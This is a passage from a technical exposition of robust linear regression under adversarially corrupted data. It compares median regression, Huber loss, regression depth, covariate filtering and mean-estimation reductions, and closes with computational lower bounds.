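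In the earlier example, the clean feature is standard normal, the true slope is 0, and one sample in a hundred sits at (100, 1000). The corrupted samples have a total weight of αx₀ = 0.01 × 100 = 1, while the clean samples have 0.99 times the average of |x|, or 0.79. The corrupted samples, which have a slope of 10, therefore hold more than half the weight, so the median-regression slope is exactly 10, compared with 9.90 for least squares.

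The table moves the corrupted samples along the x-axis, keeping their response at 1000, with ordinary noise of standard deviation 1.

| x₀ | Corrupted weight αx₀ | Median-regression slope | Least-squares slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.013 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 50.3 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 19.2 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 9.90 |

Median regression is far better until x₀ reaches about 79, where the two weights are equal. Beyond that point, the adversary can produce any slope by choosing y₀. A smaller α only moves the tipping point outwards, to about 8,000 for α = 0.0001. The earlier point-mass example from Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this effect by sending both the feature and the slope to infinity, which makes the error infinite too. The Huber loss has the same tipping point because its threshold scales the largest possible pull of the clean data and of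 the outliers equally. With a threshold of 1, it gives a slope of 9.99 at x₀ = 100.

### Rare features and convex losses

A milder form of the problem arises even when the adversary can change only the responses, if some genuine features are large and very rare. Chen and colleagues proved that no convex loss avoids it when the corruption may depend on the features.

In one example, the feature x is −L with probability α/(10L) and 1 otherwise, where L is a large number. The true slope is 0 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The adversary replaces a share α of the responses at x = 1 with L + 1 and leaves the samples at x = −L unchanged.

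With a convex loss, the clipped residual can level off as the residual grows, but it can never fall. A corrupted sample, with its residual of about L, therefore pulls at least as hard as any residual up to L could. The rare samples have a feature L times as large, but there are so few of them that their combined pull is at most a tenth of the corrupted samples' pull. The slope has to move by at least α/2 before the ordinary samples at x = 1 restore the balance. (If the loss is lopsided and already errs in the other direction, the adversary uses −L − 1 instead.)

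A slope error of α/2 shifts the prediction by only α/2 at x = 1, but by αL/2 at x = −L. Samples at x = −L are rare, but the mean squared prediction error is still at least α³L/40. For α = 0.1, median regression has a slope of 0.126 whatever L is, and its mean squared prediction error is 0.17 for L = 1000 and 158 for L = 1 million. This does not happen with normal features, because rare values contribute too little of their mean square.

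Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by going back to the squared loss, which punishes large errors on rare samples heavily, and choosing which samples to count:

1. Start with some candidate w.
2. Give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 so that the weighted sum of squared residuals is as small as possible. The total weight must stay close to n, and in every direction the weighted features must keep at least about a share 1 − α of their original mean square.
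3. Fit weighted least squares to get a new w, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until w settles.

The second condition in step 2 is new. The clean samples satisfy it on their own because the adversary corrupts responses at random. In the example with L = 1000, the rare samples account for 10 of the 11 units of mean square, so the weights cannot drop many of them. The corrupted samples account for 0.1, so the weights can drop them. When α is 1/3 or more, repeating the steps can lead to a wrong answer, so Chen and colleagues use a slower method.

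The condition does not help if the adversary can also choose the features, because it could place its own samples at −L, where they would be indistinguishable from the rare genuine ones. The methods that follow therefore make an assumption about the clean features, usually that they are normal or at least have bounded fourth moments.

### Regression depth

Median regression on a line through the origin fails because of the weights |x|, so one could drop them. The five spring rows have slopes of 2.3, 1.8, 2.03, 2.05 and 0.075, and their plain median is 2.03.

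Regression depth, which Gao's estimator maximizes, extends the plain median to many features. In symbols, the depth of a candidate w is

min over directions v of P(⟨v, x⟩ · (y − ⟨w, x⟩) ≥ 0).

When the product is positive, moving w slightly in direction v brings the fit closer to the sample. If the depth is low, moving w in some direction would bring the fit closer to nearly all the samples, so w is a poor candidate. With one feature, the w with the greatest depth is the median of y/x.

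Each sample counts once in this probability, however large its features or its residual. Corrupted samples can therefore change it by at most α in any direction. This lets us work out how far they can move the estimate, for example when the features are standard normal, the noise is normal and n is infinite.

At w*, the residual of a clean sample is pure noise, so the product is positive half the time in every direction. With contamination the depth of w* is still at least (1 − α)/2. Now take a candidate at distance Δ from w*, and let v point from w* to the candidate. Among clean samples the probability is only

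½ − arctan(Δ/σ)/π,

and the corrupted samples can add at most α to the total. For the candidate to be at least as deep as w*, we need

(1 − α)(½ − arctan(Δ/σ)/π) + α ≥ (1 − α)/2,

which rearranges to Δ ≤ σ·tan(πα/(1 − α)). For α = 0.01 that is 0.032σ, twice the error that no method can avoid. The bound is finite for any α below 1/3, and it contains no feature or response of the adversary's. In the example with corrupted samples at (100, 1000), a slope of 10 has depth 0.04, the true slope has depth 0.495, and the deepest slope is 0.016.

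Gao's estimator reaches the best possible rate, but it is hard to compute. The depth of a single candidate depends on how each direction v splits the samples by the sign of ⟨v, x⟩. With 1,000 samples and ten features there are about 5 × 10²¹ such splits, and computing the estimator also requires a search over candidates. Faster searches exist when there are only a few features, but the maximization is infeasible for large d.

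### Filtering the features before the fit

One possible fix is to remove samples with suspicious features before fitting, as most analysts would do with the 40 kg row. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) showed in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* that doing this systematically makes Huber regression work even when the features are corrupted.

They assume that the clean features have mean zero, are uncorrelated, and have mean square 1 in every direction. (If the covariance is known but different, a linear transformation brings the features to this form.) The adversary may inspect the data and replace any αn samples, which is more than Huber contamination allows. The method runs as follows:

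1. Group the samples into pairs and replace each pair with its difference divided by √2. This makes the noise symmetric and keeps the mean squares at 1, but roughly doubles the corrupted share.
2. Find the direction in which the features have the largest mean square.
3. If that mean square is close to 1, go to step 4. Otherwise delete some samples at random, with a higher probability for those that extend further in this direction, and return to step 2.
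4. Run Huber regression on the samples that are left.

If 1% of the samples are at x₀ = 100, the mean squared feature is 100.99, of which the corrupted samples contribute 100. If samples are deleted with probability proportional to their squared feature, about 99 of every 100 deletions remove a corrupted sample.

An adversary who knows about the filter will choose smaller features, which give the corrupted samples little leverage. Suppose the filter stops when the features' mean square is at most 1.1 in every direction. Ignoring the few clean samples the filter has deleted, the clean samples contribute about 0.99, which leaves at most 0.11 for the corrupted ones. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the corrupted samples' average pull under the absolute loss is at most √(0.01 × 0.11) = 0.033. The clean samples can exert a pull of up to 0.79, so the fit moves by only about 0.04σ.

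When there are many features, the filter has to look for a direction rather than at the size of each sample. In the earlier example, all 100 features equal 1 in every corrupted sample, and neither the length nor any single entry distinguishes those samples from clean ones. But in the direction in which all features increase together, the mean square is 1.99 instead of 1, so the filter starts deleting samples there.

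For normal features, Pensia and colleagues prove an error of order

σ(√(d/n) + α√log(1/α)).

At α = 0.01 the extra factor √log(1/α) is 2.1, so the method comes close to the best possible rate. If we know only that the fourth moments are bounded, the rate worsens from σα to σα^(3/4), or from 0.01σ to 0.032σ, and no method can improve on that order.

The threshold of the Huber loss can be estimated from the data. One can fit median regression to the first half of the samples, compute the residuals on the second half, and use a high quantile of their absolute values as the threshold. The fit may be quite rough, since the threshold needs to be right only up to a constant factor. Unlike the threshold of Norman and colleagues, this threshold does not depend on a guess about the length of w*.

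Huber was sceptical of methods that merely suppress such samples. In a textbook passage that Pensia and colleagues quote, he argues that the statistician should disentangle sizeable minority groups. The four giant stars in the CYG OB1 data support his view, because a filter would delete them even though they are accurately measured stars of a different kind.

### Turning regression into estimating a mean

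Under Huber's model, a fast algorithm can remove the factor √log(1/α). Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*. They look at the distribution of the features among samples with a given response, whereas the usual approach looks at how the response depends on the features.

If the slope is positive, samples with a high response tend to have a high feature. For standard normal features and normal noise this is exact. Among clean samples with response y, the features are normal with mean

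y · w* / (σ² + ‖w*‖²),

which points in the direction of w*. They are still standard normal in every direction perpendicular to w*. So one can estimate w* by estimating the mean of a normal distribution, a problem for which good robust methods exist.

In outline, the algorithm works like this:

1. Get a rough estimate from an earlier fast method, with error of order σα·log(1/α), and subtract its predictions from the responses. The remaining coefficients, u, are tiny.
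2. Keep only samples whose new response is near a chosen value, say σ. Their features have mean close to u/σ and are almost standard normal otherwise.
3. Estimate this mean robustly, multiply it by σ, and add the rough estimate back.

With σ = 1 and a remaining slope of 0.05, samples with a response near 1 have features that average 0.05 instead of 0. An error of order α in this average causes an error of order σα in the slope.

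An adversary who guesses the chosen value can give every corrupted sample that value. If the learner instead keeps only samples with responses between σ and 2σ, about 14 per cent of the clean samples remain, and the corrupted share can rise from 1 per cent to 7. This increases the error by only a constant factor. The actual algorithm keeps each sample with a probability that depends on its response.

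Filtering in one direction at a time is too imprecise for step 3, because it cannot bring the largest mean square much below 1 + α·log(1/α), which leaves an error of order α√log(1/α) in the mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues filter in about log(1/α) perpendicular directions at once. A normally distributed sample is rarely far from the mean in many directions together, so the cut-off can be stricter without losing many clean samples. Afterwards, only a few directions can still have an inflated mean square. The algorithm searches those exhaustively and uses the ordinary average in the others.

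The algorithm achieves an error of order σα with about d/α² samples, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the data set. For 100 features and α = 0.01, that is about a million samples, which is also the number at which the error without contamination, √(d/n), falls to α. No earlier polynomial-time algorithm reached σα for regression, and whether one could was an open question.

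Huber's adversary can only add samples. If it could also delete clean samples, there is evidence that any fast algorithm for the underlying problem of estimating a mean would have an error larger by a factor of √log(1/α). Without a limit on computing time, the best error has the same order whether or not the adversary can delete samples.

### Wrong entries and corrupted time series

So far, corruption has affected whole samples, but in practice one sensor often fails while the others keep working. *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who inspects the data and changes a fraction α of each feature's entries, in different samples for different features. With 100 features and α = 0.01, every sample can then have a wrong entry.

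Subtracting a rough estimate's predictions no longer helps. One wrong entry makes the prediction wrong, so the new response is wrong as well, and the share of bad responses can rise from α to αd. The error therefore depends on the length of w*, unlike the σα of whole-pair contamination. When w* is at least as long as σ, and α lies between about 1/d and 1/√d, the best possible error is of order

α√d · ‖w*‖.

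With 10,000 features and α = 0.001, the error is a tenth of the length of w*, ignoring constants. Estimating each coefficient separately, as a trimmed mean of the response times that feature, achieves this error because E[yx] = w* for standard normal features. When α is of order 1/√d or more, no method improves on an estimate of zero by more than a constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that these limits hold even if every response is correct and the learner knows which entries are wrong.

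In a linear dynamical system, the state at each step is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus noise. Each state is the response of one step and the features of the next, so one bad state spoils two samples. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, study a single time series of n steps with d-dimensional states, where an adversary has arbitrarily altered a share α of the states at times chosen independently of the data. For a stable system whose matrix has k non-zero entries, their estimator has an error of order √(k/n) + √(dα), up to logarithmic factors, where the error is the square root of the summed squared errors of the entries. With d = 10 and α = 0.01, the second term is 0.32, however long the series. They think this is probably close to optimal for a learner who also wants to estimate the corruptions, but not for one who only needs the matrix.

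### What fast algorithms probably cannot do

Most of the evidence on computing time concerns statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages accurate to within a tolerance τ. The number of averages represents the running time, and 1/τ² represents the sample size.

A lower bound for such algorithms is good evidence because most known robust methods are of this kind. It isn't proof, because another algorithm might use individual samples in ways that averages don't capture.

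The filter of Pensia and colleagues compares mean squares with 1, which requires knowing the covariance of the features. If the covariance is unknown, a mean square of 2 in some direction may be genuine, and the method's guarantee weakens from nearly σα to σ√α, or 0.1σ for α = 0.01. They cite a 2019 result by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart that fast statistical-query algorithms need about d² samples (a million for d = 1,000 features) to do substantially better against an adversary who sees the data.

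The second limit applies even in the mild setting of feature-independent corruption with clean features and no ordinary noise. A learner with unlimited time needs about d/(1 − α) samples there, and the best fast algorithms use about d/(1 − α)². In October 2025, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that fast statistical-query algorithms need at least about

√d/(1 − α)²

samples, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 features and 99 per cent corruption, the three formulas give 10,000 samples with unlimited time, a million for the best fast algorithms, and a lower bound of 100,000. The lower bound adds something only when the clean share is below about 1/√d, which is 10 per cent in this case.

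Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an example in which the corruption takes values on an evenly spaced grid that includes zero, with probabilities shaped like a normal curve. The probability of zero is the share of clean responses, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer. A learner that works with averages can barely distinguish this corruption from normal noise, so it gains nothing from the responses that lie exactly on the true line. They conjecture that the true requirement is d/(1 − α)² samples, as for the known algorithms, but their example cannot show this because a fast algorithm solves the example with about √d/(1 − α)² samples.

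The third limit applies when the features are clean but the corruption of the responses depends on them. More data can then reduce the error below σα, but extremely slowly. In April 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues gave evidence that no fast algorithm can reduce it below σα by more than a constant factor. With unlimited time, about (d/α²)·e^(q²) samples are enough to reach an error of σα/q, so the number is proportional to d. For a fast statistical-query algorithm, the number of samples needed is d raised to a power of order q². The same limit holds for tests that compute a low-degree polynomial of the data, another common model of fast algorithms.

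The proof conditions on the response, as the 2023 algorithm does. The adversary can choose the corrupted responses so that, for every value of the response, the component of the features along w* matches a standard normal variable in about q² moments, including the mean and variance. The mean that the 2023 algorithm estimates then contains no information about w*, so the learner must examine higher-order moments, whose number grows as a power of d.

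In this version, median regression has an error of order σ(√(d/n) + α) and can be computed with a standard linear program. If the evidence is right, no fast method can achieve a better order when the features are clean.
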